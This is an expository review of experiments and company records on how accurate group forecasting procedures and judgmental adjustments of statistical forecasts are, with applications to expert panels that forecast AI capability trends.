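Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each of four procedures: Delphi, nominal groups, open meetings and prediction markets. In the open meetings, members talked until they had a joint answer. In the markets, students used play money to trade contracts that would pay an amount equal to the true answer to a question, so a contract's last price served as the group's estimate. Most groups had four to six members. Each session lasted an hour, and the most accurate groups or traders won small prizes.

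All ten questions asked for a percentage and gave an older figure. For example, students read that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last column was recalculated from the published results for each question.

| Procedure | Mean absolute error | Gain over members' first estimates | Gain over the simple average of those estimates | The same gain without the vehicle question |
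|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 | −0.5 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 | −0.3 |
| Open meetings | 7.21 | – | – | – |

The four overall errors did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Most of the improvement over individuals came from averaging. The Delphi groups' answers were 3.60 points closer to the truth than their members' first estimates, but a simple average of those first estimates would have achieved about 85% of that gain. Only Delphi beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin, on a one-sided test.

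Much of that gain came from one question, about motor vehicle production, and without it the nominal groups did worse than the simple average. Graefe and Armstrong also used the mean for the simple average but the median for the final Delphi and nominal-group estimates. Part of the gain may therefore come from the median's resistance to extreme answers, and an organiser could get the same benefit by taking the median of the first-round answers.

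Delphi's lead over open meetings also depended heavily on one question, the share of overweight children, which the meetings missed by 14 points and Delphi by about 4. The nominal groups may have been at a disadvantage because they wrote down joint answers during the discussion, before the members separated to make their final estimates. This made them more like open meetings than nominal groups are supposed to be.

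The students rated nominal groups most favourably in seven of eight categories and found prediction markets hardest to use. Graefe and Armstrong suspected that the markets did poorly because traders could not explain their trades. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in the results.

With 11 groups per procedure, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that a comparison of five-member and nine-member Delphi panels would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people, for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect. Most of the other experiments that compared procedures were also small.

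### Nominal groups against Delphi

Gustafson and colleagues (1973) asked people to judge the odds that a person of a given height was male rather than female, a task described in Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978). Nominal groups had a clear advantage, coming closest to the true odds, and Delphi groups were furthest away. According to Rowe and Wright, the Delphi groups did worse than their own first-round average on seven of the eight items, and on six they did worse than people who never interacted.

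The measure may have exaggerated these differences, as Gregory Fischer, who ran a similar experiment, argued. If the true odds are 20 to 1 and a group says 40 to 1, its error is 20 in odds but only 2.4 percentage points in probability (97.6% instead of 95.2%). If the true odds are 2 to 1 and the group says 1 to 1, its error is only 1 in odds but 17 points in probability (50% instead of 67%). An average of errors in odds therefore depends mostly on questions where everyone is nearly certain.

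Later experiments used scoring rules for probabilities and found smaller differences. Gough (1975) asked for probability distributions on general-knowledge questions. Nominal groups again came first, but by so little that Seaver doubted Gough's recommendation of them. Fischer's participants estimated the chances that a first-year student's grades would fall into each of four bands, given the student's sex, school grades and test scores. The procedures performed almost identically. In *When oracles fail* (1981), Fischer concluded that combining several experts' forecasts works much better than relying on one expert, but the choice of method makes little practical difference.

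In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) gave 324 students four problems, including the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. Each student estimated three times. Between estimates, nominal groups talked, Delphi groups read one another's answers and reasons, and a third set of students reconsidered alone. Measured by absolute error, the nominal groups were significantly less accurate than both the Delphi groups and the averages of people working alone. Reviewers nevertheless usually count this experiment, too, as showing no difference between Delphi and nominal groups.

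Much of that gap existed before anyone had spoken. The nominal groups' first estimates of Jupiter's diameter averaged 154,000 miles, compared with 95,990 for the Delphi groups. The true figure is 86,800. The significant result may therefore reflect which students were in which groups more than the effect of talking.

More worrying for the method, the Delphi groups became less accurate on three of the four problems over the three rounds, while their confidence rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Their average estimate for Jupiter, for example, rose from 95,990 to 173,100 miles. Boje and Murnighan noticed students claiming expertise, such as an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank, to influence the others. In the published version, *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* (1982), they reported that averages of people working alone were somewhat more accurate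 than either group method.

Seaver's own experiment shows why members can improve while the panel does not. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, answered two-choice questions and gave the probability that they were right. Each group used five procedures on different questions: no interaction, Delphi, a nominal group, a mixture of Delphi and nominal group, and discussion until everyone agreed. On Seaver's score, always answering 50% earns 0.5, and complete confidence in the right answer earns 1. Interaction raised individuals' average score from 0.494 to 0.541, but raised the score of the groups' simple averages only from 0.562 to 0.577. Discussion gave each member some of the benefit that averaging had already given the group. It also made the groups' probabilities more extreme and less well calibrated.

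Seaver also tried giving more weight to members rated as more knowledgeable, by themselves or by others, but this made little difference. Rowe and Wright report one experiment in which averaging only the best-qualified people's estimates improved accuracy, provided the researchers identified those people by an outside measure of expertise rather than by their confidence.

### What the review tallies count

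Rowe and Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments twice, first in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and again in 2001. Delphi beat simple averages in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat open meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Nominal groups did better than Delphi in two studies and worse in one, with no notable difference in three.

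The 12 wins vary in strength. Five studies reported significant improvement over the rounds, though two of these may be separate analyses of the same data. In five others, Delphi did better on most questions or by a margin that was not significant. The last two found an improvement only in some conditions. In one, by Parenté and colleagues, Delphi panels became better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

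Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that had not tested accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced Delphi's lead over open meetings from 5–1 to 3–1. Some of the research cited in favour of structured groups measured something other than accuracy. Seaver notes that a 1974 study by Van de Ven and Delbecq, the inventors of the nominal group technique, compared how many ideas groups produced and how satisfied members were.

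A tally also counts every study equally, regardless of the size of the gain or the number of panels. Brockhoff (1975), for example, compared panels of four sizes but ran only one panel of each size. The reviews are good evidence that Delphi helps more often than it harms, but they give no reliable estimate of how much it helps.

### What makes people change their minds for the better

A panel's answer can improve between rounds just because its members think again, even without feedback from the others. Rowe and Wright cite two experiments that separated the effect of rethinking from that of feedback by having some participants re-estimate without it. In both, feedback added nothing or did harm. However, most experimenters gave participants little more than an average, and in Rowe and Wright's own experiment, reasons were more useful than averages.

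Bolger and colleagues looked for improvement in forecasts with a design that needed fewer resources. They collected answers and reasons from 30 people on ten short-term yes-or-no questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Another 252 people answered the same questions, and each then saw 6 to 18 of the collected answers with reasons, presented as coming from fellow panelists. They could then revise their own answers.

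Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten, although two-thirds of the answers they saw always disagreed with their own. Changes for the better and worse roughly cancelled out. Participants who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but this did not make them significantly more accurate.

The design made improvement harder than it would be in a real panel. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right at first, so a real panel's majority would have pulled the others towards the correct answer. In the experiment, everyone who was right faced a majority arguing for the wrong answer. The yes-or-no format also prevented people from partly revising their forecasts. The experiment does show that people are reluctant to abandon a forecast, even when most of the reasons they see support the other answer.

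Organisers may improve a group's estimates by changing what it discusses. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026) tested the Fermi method, in which people break a quantity into parts they can estimate. In one experiment, 80 people used the method in groups of four and 80 used it alone, and the groups were more accurate. Members of an AI panel could estimate growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms separately before discussing the date of a milestone.

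### Tests of the IDEA protocol

Researchers have mostly tested IDEA on events that had not yet happened, so the evidence is closer to forecasting. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used it to predict geopolitical events and reported that it performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

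A follow-up paper, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018), addressed the risk that discussion makes experts' errors more alike. The experts lost a modest amount of independence, but the gain in accuracy compensated for it. In the error formula, s² fell by enough to outweigh the rise in r.

Hemming and colleagues scored their Great Barrier Reef panels once the outcomes were known. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the discussion round improved both. The participants in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* predicted whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would replicate, and were right about 84% of them.

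These results are more encouraging than those from the student experiments, but the comparisons are weaker. The replication study did not test a rival procedure, and Hemming and colleagues compared rounds and individuals instead of testing IDEA against Delphi or nominal groups. People who helped develop the protocol also took part in the tests. Participants had time to research the questions, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from information they would have found without discussion.

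### Focus groups and open meetings

*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* lists focus groups, nominal groups and Delphi as the most common techniques for group forecasting, but none of the experiments described here included a focus group. Researchers would have to add an estimating step to a focus group before they could score its forecasts.

Open meetings are the nearest substitute for focus groups because members talk face to face, know who holds each view and can defer to the most confident speaker. Their record against Delphi suggests that an estimate agreed in a focus group would probably be less accurate than one from a structured panel. The comparison is imperfect because focus groups have a moderator. A good moderator restrains dominant speakers and draws out quiet ones, which should improve the estimate, but the moderator's summary can introduce errors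 that an open meeting would not have.

### From students to AI forecasters

Graefe and Armstrong's students had little to tell one another because they all drew on similar general knowledge. Structured exchange should help more when members know different things, such as when a group is choosing a site for a shop and one member knows the rents and another knows the traffic. An AI panel with varied expertise should therefore gain more from feedback than the students did, but three researchers who have all studied METR's chart may not.

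Experts could gain more or less from Delphi than students do. Students who know nothing about Jupiter have no reason to resist the group's average, while experts can insist on a good argument before changing their estimates. This should reduce false agreement, but also useful corrections. Riggs (1983) found that Delphi improved students' forecasts of a college football score more when they had more information about the game, which suggests that people who know their subject gain more.

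A simple average probably compares better with discussion on forecasts than on factual questions. On an almanac question, someone may remember part of the answer, and discussion can spread it. Members of an AI panel have no such answer to recall when they forecast next year's time horizon, and a chip shortage or a new training method could make them all wrong together. Brockhoff found Delphi more accurate than open meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although Rowe and Wright point out that the forecasts may have been harder.

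Student groups also have no bosses. On a real panel, an AI lab's head of research may speak first, and junior colleagues may be unwilling to disagree in front of others. Graefe and Armstrong expected open meetings to perform worse in these conditions, and nominal groups probably would too, since their members also discuss face to face. Delphi's advantage should therefore be larger outside experiments. But Delphi's experimental results benefit from everyone staying to the end of the session, whereas a Delphi that lasts several weeks loses participants.

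One absurd estimate does limited damage to an average of percentages, because a percentage cannot go above 100. AI time horizons have no such ceiling, and experts can differ by several doublings. Boje and Murnighan's question about the diameter of Jupiter also had no upper limit, and because they used the mean, a few wild guesses could distort each group's answer. For such quantities, taking the median or averaging on a doubling scale may improve accuracy more than choosing between Delphi and nominal groups.

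Most importantly, the students started with at most one old figure, while an AI panel usually starts with a forecast that may already be good. Its members can therefore make the forecast worse by changing it.

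## Adjusting a statistical forecast

An adjustment is useful only if it makes the model's forecast more accurate. Suppose the trend line gives 80 hours and a panel raises the figure to 120. The change reduces the error only if the true value is above 100, the halfway point. If the true value is exactly 100, the panel was right to think the original forecast was too low, but both forecasts miss by 20.

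Most of the evidence on adjusting statistical forecasts comes from sales forecasting, where software projects future sales from past sales and a committee reviews the result. Sales one month ahead are easier to predict than AI progress, but researchers have thousands of adjusted sales forecasts to compare with outcomes.

### Groups that revise sound and distorted forecasts

In *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011) had 24 groups of three business students act as a company's forecasting committees. Each group had a marketing director, whose instructions favoured high forecasts, a production director, who wanted low ones to avoid unsold stock, and a forecasting executive, who defended the computer's forecasts. The researchers generated artificial sales histories of 11 values each and forecast the twelfth with exponential smoothing,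 a method that gives recent values more weight. Eight groups received these forecasts unchanged, eight received them raised by 15% and eight lowered by 15%.

The students first worked alone on 20 products, and the researchers averaged the three answers in each group. The groups then discussed 20 other products and agreed on a forecast for each. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a share of the true value.

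| Forecast supplied | Its error, first 20 products | Error of members' average | Its error, other 20 products | Error after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.5% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Raised by 15% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Lowered by 15% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 17.1% | 13.1% |

When the supplied forecast was sound, averaging the members' revisions made it worse and discussion made no difference. When it was distorted, both methods helped, but neither fully restored the accuracy of the sound forecast. Discussion recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy when the forecast was too low and about a quarter when it was too high. Önkal and colleagues suspected that optimism explained the gap, since the groups seemed reluctant to lower a pleasing sales figure.

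These results may overstate the benefit of discussion, because it always came after the students had practised alone, and it involved different products. The students also had some information that the computer lacked. For example, their instructions could point out that sales usually fall more sharply after a promotion than the computer had allowed. Even so, the groups with sound forecasts did not improve on them.

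In a second experiment, the same researchers tested the effect of the roles by giving sound forecasts for 20 products to 13 groups of MBA students, seven with roles and six without (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012, *Wisdom of group forecasts*). The groups without roles changed 92% of the forecasts, by an average of 8.8%, while those with roles changed 67%, by an average of 4.3%. Errors were 11.7% without roles and 10.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance with so few groups.

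The groups without roles lowered forecasts nearly twice as often as they raised them, so a group with no stake in high sales may not lean towards optimistic figures. Giving one panel member the job of defending the trend line, as the forecasting executive did in the experiment, may also help, though the researchers did not test that role separately.

### What happened to adjusted forecasts in four companies

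*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from four British-based companies: a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. The data include the computer's figure, the final figure and the actual sales for each forecast. The manufacturers forecast a month ahead and changed between 61% and 92% of the computer's figures. The retailer forecast a week ahead and changed about one in ten.

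| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast reduced error on every measure. When the manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because a minority of increases were far too large. Percentage errors also weight overestimates more heavily, since a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount.

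In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall. If the manufacturers had made only the downward adjustments, the reduction would have been about 9 points.

About 34% of the manufacturers' increases and 28% of their cuts were in the wrong direction, which always makes a forecast worse. Another 32% of the increases and 25% of the cuts were in the right direction but too large, which makes a forecast worse only if the change is more than twice what was needed. Therefore, between 34% and 66% of the increases and between 28% and 54% of the cuts made the forecast worse.

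The retailer's increases look much worse, with about half in the wrong direction, but its staff often estimated how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales, and called that estimate a forecast. An AI panel could make the same mistake if some members gave the time horizon they expected and others gave the highest one that a safety team should prepare for.

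Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers, 74% of the larger half of increases went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think that people need courage to make a large change, so they make one only when they have a good reason. Many small changes seemed to be made only to show that the forecaster was doing the job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they tire.

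When Fildes and colleagues removed the smaller half of the adjustments in data they had set aside, accuracy did not reliably improve, because most of the damage came from large upward adjustments. They also found that adjustments that continued the latest movement in sales cut the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 points after a fall, while adjustments against it made little difference.

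Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people tend to flatten long-term trends when they forecast by judgment. A panel that lowers a forecast of a steep trend such as AI's may therefore be reacting to the steepness of the curve and not to evidence of a slowdown. The success of downward changes in sales forecasting is no reason to prefer them here, because the main danger in those companies was enthusiasm about promotions.

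In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, the largest collection of such records, and found less support for adjustment. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones were the most useful. The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the computer lacked, and forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

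### Mixing model and judgment in fixed proportions

An organiser can limit the damage from excessive changes to a model's forecast by averaging it with the people's forecast. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor (1986) had two groups each forecast 68 monthly series by two judgmental methods, then combined these forecasts with one another or with a statistical forecast. The combinations were more accurate than single forecasts, especially at short horizons and for series that were easy to predict. Averaging also worked far better than having people combine the forecasts by judgment.

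Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed the best-known rule, which gives half the weight to the model and half to the manager. They called it "a nonoptimal but pragmatic solution" (quoted in Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018, *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*). The rule combines two independent forecasts. If a panel has already seen the model's figure, the rule halves the panel's change to that figure.

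If a panel raises a trend-line forecast of 80 hours to 120, the mixed forecast is their average, 100. This is the most accurate of the three if the true value is between 90 and 110. The trend line is more accurate below 90, and the panel's figure is more accurate above 110. Averaging therefore suits panels that tend to adjust too much, and it reduces accuracy when a panel has adjusted too little or by exactly the right amount.

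Fildes and colleagues tested the rule on their companies' later data and found both effects. For the manufacturers' increases, the median error was 21.0% for the computer's forecasts, 21.7% for the final forecasts and 18.1% for the mixture. For the retailer's cuts, which were mostly sound, the mixture raised the mean error from 23.6% to 27.8%.

Weights estimated from each company's own past adjustments did better overall. They reduced the mean error of the retailer's increases from 47.7% to 27.4% and that of its cuts from 23.6% to 18.9%. For the manufacturers' increases, they reduced it from 42.5% to 32.9%, which was no better than the computer's unadjusted forecast (32.3%). Estimating such weights takes hundreds of resolved adjustments by the same people. A panel on AI has few or none, so equal weights are more realistic.

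### Letting people choose the model

A panel can also choose which model to use and leave its forecast unadjusted. Petropoulos and colleagues tested this with 693 people, including 90 practitioners, on 32 monthly series. The candidates were four versions of exponential smoothing, with or without a trend and with or without a seasonal pattern. About half the participants looked at the four forecasts on a graph and picked one. The others said whether they saw a trend and a seasonal pattern in the data, and the software applied the matching model.

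The benchmark was the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula that rewards a close fit to past data and penalises complexity. The table gives the mean percentage error and a scaled error, which is the forecast error divided by the typical month-to-month change in the past data.

| Way of choosing | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.5% | 1.10 |
| Formula | 24.6% | 0.97 |
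| One person, picking a forecast | 23.5% | 1.03 |
| One person, identifying patterns | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Average of all four models, no choice | 22.0% | 0.99 |
| Average of the formula's choice and one person's | 22.9% | 0.93 |
| Five people, identifying patterns, combined | 21.7% | 0.90 |

Individuals did about as well as the formula. They picked the best model less often but were better at avoiding the worst one. When the researchers weighted each model by its votes from a group of five, the result almost always beat the formula. Practitioners were mostly no better than students. The comparison favoured the formula, because the researchers had selected the series so that it would find the best model half the time, compared with 36% in the full collection.

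Much of the benefit came from not relying on a single model. A simple average of all four models, with no human input, nearly matched the groups of five on percentage error but not on scaled error.

AI forecasters face a similar choice when they decide how much of the past to extrapolate. Starting from a one-hour time horizon, METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give horizons of 3.6, 6.9 and 17.2 hours a year later. If one of five experts votes for the slowest rate and two vote for each of the others, averaging the number of doublings across the votes gives 8.7 hours. The experts judge which past period is most relevant, without having to guess the future time horizon.

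### Averaged economists against the Australian Treasury

Economic forecasting has a longer record of separate opinions that can be compared with an official forecast. For *Can Groups Improve Expert Economic and Financial Forecasts?*, Smith, Hanea and Burgman (2022) compiled 14,860 forecasts by 154 economists from Australian newspaper surveys published twice a year between 1996 and 2016. They covered growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and exchange rates. For 229 of the forecasts, the researchers could compare the economists with the Australian Treasury, which relies on economic models and advice from government departments, banks and others.

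The economists never discussed their answers, so their combined forecast is a simple average, though Smith and colleagues call it a nominal group. Across all the shared questions, this average was consistently more accurate than the Treasury's forecasts. But when the researchers divided the questions into 17 subjects, the Treasury was more accurate in nine and the economists in eight, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Giving more weight to economists with better records produced the most accurate forecast in only three subjects.

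The economists did better when the researchers calculated the weights from every question each economist had answered. Both the weighted and the simple averages then beat the Treasury in all three broad areas, and by a significant margin on Australian indicators such as prices and unemployment.

The economists answered a month or two after the Treasury finished its forecasts, so they had slightly newer information and could have read the Treasury's figures. Smith and colleagues doubted that the delay mattered, because forecasts made six months ahead were no more accurate than those made twelve months ahead. One economist beat the Treasury consistently over many years, but a government would have had to identify that person in advance to benefit.

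The comparison suggests that a free average of outside opinions can be as accurate as a well-resourced institution's forecasts. It does not show that the economists could have improved the Treasury's forecasts by adjusting them, because they were not asked to do that.

### Trend impact analysis

The adjustments so far were single changes to a forecast, with the reasons left in the forecaster's head or in the minutes. Trend impact analysis asks for the reasons first, as events with probabilities and sizes, and calculates the change from them. Theodore Gordon, who had worked on RAND's long-range Delphi of 1964, developed the method in the 1970s. It has four steps:

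1. An analyst fits a baseline to past data and extends it, assuming that nothing new happens.
2. A panel lists events that could push the quantity off the baseline.
3. For each event, the panel estimates the probability that it will happen by a given date, how soon it would take effect, how large the effect would be and whether it would fade.
4. A computer simulates the forecast period thousands of times. In each run it draws at random which events happen and when, and shifts the baseline accordingly. The results form a distribution.

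The panel can use Delphi or a nominal group for the second and third steps.

The earlier invented baseline rises from 10 hours to 80 in a year. The panel gives a 30% chance that delays to new data centres will remove one doubling, which halves the result, and a 20% chance that a new training method will add two doublings, which quadruples it. If the two events are independent, there are four possible outcomes.

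| Events that happen | Probability | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delays only | 24% | 40 hours |
| Neither | 56% | 80 hours |
| Both | 6% | 160 hours |
| New method only | 14% | 320 hours |

The panel has kept the median at 80 hours but replaced the single figure with a range from 40 to 320 hours. The mean has risen to 109 hours because the new method would have such a large effect. The median would stay at 80 unless the panel put the chance of the new method above 50%.

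A table is enough for two events with fixed effects, but a computer simulation is needed when an event's effect depends on when it happens. Suppose that the new method instead shortens the doubling time from four months to two, starting on the day it arrives. The horizon at the end of the year is about 380 hours if the method arrives after three months, and about 135 hours if it arrives after nine. The simulation represents a 20% chance of arrival over the year as a 1.8% chance in each month, and applies the faster rate from the month of arrival, if there is one.

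The method discourages people from treating a possibility as a certainty. An expert worried about data centres might cut the forecast from 80 hours to 40, a loss of one full doubling. If the expert thinks the problem has a 30% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.3 doublings, which gives a forecast of about 65 hours. The same mistake may partly explain the overlarge increases in the company records, as planners may have forecast as though a promotion were sure to succeed.

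The weakest point is deciding which events the baseline already includes. The past trend in AI already reflects new training methods, chip shortages and delayed data centres, so a panel that adds another ordinary improvement in training counts it twice. The panel should list only events that are rarer or larger than those in the fitted period, or different in kind. If it includes familiar events, it should estimate how much more often they will happen than before.

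The simulation also leaves out any event that nobody thought of, so its range is probably too narrow. The range narrows further if the analyst treats related events as independent, such as delays to several companies' data centres that a single electricity shortage could cause. None of the experiments or company records described above tested trend impact analysis, so its main proven merit is that other people can check the reasoning.

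### When an adjustment is justified

People have the clearest case for changing a forecast when they know something specific that the data do not contain. For example, a sales planner may know that a promotion starts next week, or an engineer may know that a laboratory has postponed its next large training run. A general feeling that the trend cannot last is not specific knowledge, because it gives no date or size for the change, and people could have had the same feeling at every earlier point on the curve.

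Specific knowledge is not enough if the forecaster misjudges its effect. The manufacturers' planners usually had a reason for their increases, but a third of the increases went the wrong way. Before changing a forecast, a panel should ask how far similar events moved the trend in the past, and whether the outcome is likely to be closer to the new figure than to the original one.

A forecast can also be wrong for a reason that anyone can see in the data. The groups that received distorted forecasts could compare them with past sales, and corrected part of the error. In such cases it is better to repair the statistical model than to have a panel adjust its forecast. If an AI forecast extends a trend fitted without the newest AI models, the analyst should refit the trend with those models included. A panel that adjusts the old trend for the recent acceleration has to guess at something the analyst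 can measure.

Recording the reasons for adjustments lets forecasters learn which kinds of knowledge improve forecasts. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Three of the four had forecasting systems with a notes field, but planners could not use it to explain changes they had made earlier. For each adjustment, an AI panel should record the model's figure, the new figure, the event behind the change and the date by which its effect should be visible.

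## Panels and people when a trend breaks

The sales planners in the company records mostly adjusted forecasts when the past was a fair guide to the next month. Organisers of AI panels are usually concerned with a break in the trend, where many people expect human judgment to do best. Researchers have tested this idea outside AI, but mostly on individuals or on averages of separate forecasts. Panel members also hear one another's reasons, so those results apply only partly to panels.

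### One person and a broken series

O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) asked people to forecast ten artificial series containing five kinds of discontinuity, at two levels of random noise. Simple statistical models were significantly more accurate than the people, both in the stretch where the break occurred and in the stable stretch after it. People kept changing their forecasts in response to random ups and downs, especially when the series was noisy.

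The test put people at a disadvantage because they saw the series without any context. Someone who has only the numbers has no advantage over a formula that uses the same numbers. *Judgmental Forecasting*, a review chapter by Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock, argues that people's main advantage is "broken-leg cues", facts that matter a great deal to one case but are too rare for any model to include. The name comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning will forecast better.

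People do not always use such facts well. Onkal-Atay and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Remus, O'Connor and Griggs told participants about coming discontinuities. Forecasts improved as the information became more accurate, but participants still overreacted to the latest data points and did not make full use of what they had been told. In a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes, participants received a statistical forecast to help them predict series that special events sometimes interrupted. They changed the statistical forecast when it was reliable and ignored it when it would have been a good starting point for an adjustment.

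Sanders and Ritzman (1991), in *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts*, used real business data and found a result more favourable to judgment. Judgment was better than statistical methods at estimating when a temporary change would begin, how large it would be and how long it would last, but statistical methods were better when nothing was changing. A simple rule for switching between the two significantly reduced error. Judgment may have done better here than on artificial series because a person may know what causes the changes in real ones.

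### Too slow in one setting, too quick in another

Massey and Wu (*Detecting Regime Shifts*, 2005) studied how people decide whether a change has happened. Participants watched a computer draw red and blue balls, at first from a bin with mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin with mostly blue ones. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each bin, so the researchers could compare their answers with the correct probabilities.

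The table gives the probability that the switch has already happened, given that the first ball is blue, calculated from Bayes' rule for the most extreme settings in one of the experiments.

| Chance of a switch before each draw | Bins 60% and 40% red (noisy signal) | Bins 90% and 10% red (clear signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (stable) | 4% | 19% |
| 20% (unstable) | 27% | 69% |

A blue ball should barely change someone's mind in the stable, noisy setting but should convince them in the unstable, clear one. Participants reacted much more to the ball than to the setting, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. People are therefore too slow to recognise change when it is common and the signals are clear, and too quick to see it when it is rare and the signals are noisy.

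In the experiment with these settings, 50 students predicted the colour of each next ball for money. They should have started predicting blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. In the unstable, clear setting, they waited on average until that probability was about 90%. In the stable, noisy setting, they first predicted blue when it was only 11%.

The form of the answer also mattered. In another experiment, 40 people stated the probability of a switch after each ball, and they reacted too little in 11 of 12 settings. The students who predicted colours changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal forecaster would have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a probability stay close to their previous one, while any change between two colours is a complete switch. Revising a numerical forecast resembles stating a probability, and voting on whether a trend has broken resembles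 choosing a colour, so the same experts could react too little or too much depending on which a panel asks them to do.

Practice helped little in the probability experiment. Participants improved during roughly the first quarter of the session and then plateaued, although they were told after each sequence when the switch had happened. AI forecasters get far less feedback. They also do not know how often growth rates change, and a single time-horizon estimate can have an interval several doublings wide. If growth rates rarely change, AI forecasting is close to the stable, noisy setting, and the main danger is reading too much into one impressive model. If they change often and the measurements improve, the danger is waiting too long to adjust the forecast.

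Companies have both missed real changes and reacted to changes that never came. The bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its dominance of the American market. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to X-ray manufacturing and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the industry never made the change. Massey and Wu, who give both examples, warn that they are anecdotes. They add that people with a stake in the old regime may be slower to accept a new one, which is relevant to panelists who have built careers on one approach to AI.

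### Averaged experts and falling energy costs

Newer energy technologies are a close parallel to AI because their costs have followed steep trends for decades. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts as of various past years against actual 2019 costs for six technologies. Some forecasts came from expert elicitations, in which specialists gave ranges for future costs, usually without a group discussion. The others came from two formulas. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and Moore's law assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each year.

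The formulas captured the 2019 costs within their ranges more often than the experts did, and their medians were closer. The experts were also generally more confident, giving narrower ranges for 2030. However, both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. Averaging more experts would not have removed this shared error.

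The comparison covers one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together, so it provides fewer than six independent tests. The researchers make the same point in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the climate research centre CMCC. Other evidence is consistent with the comparison's result. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past expert forecasts often find them inaccurate and seriously overconfident. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a database of about 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks put the price of a battery pack at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

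*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind-energy experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, which would make wind cheaper than experts had predicted in 2015. The paper attributes the change partly to cost reductions between the two surveys. It was sensible for the experts to lower their forecasts after costs fell, but refitting a trend line in 2020 would also have lowered the forecast.

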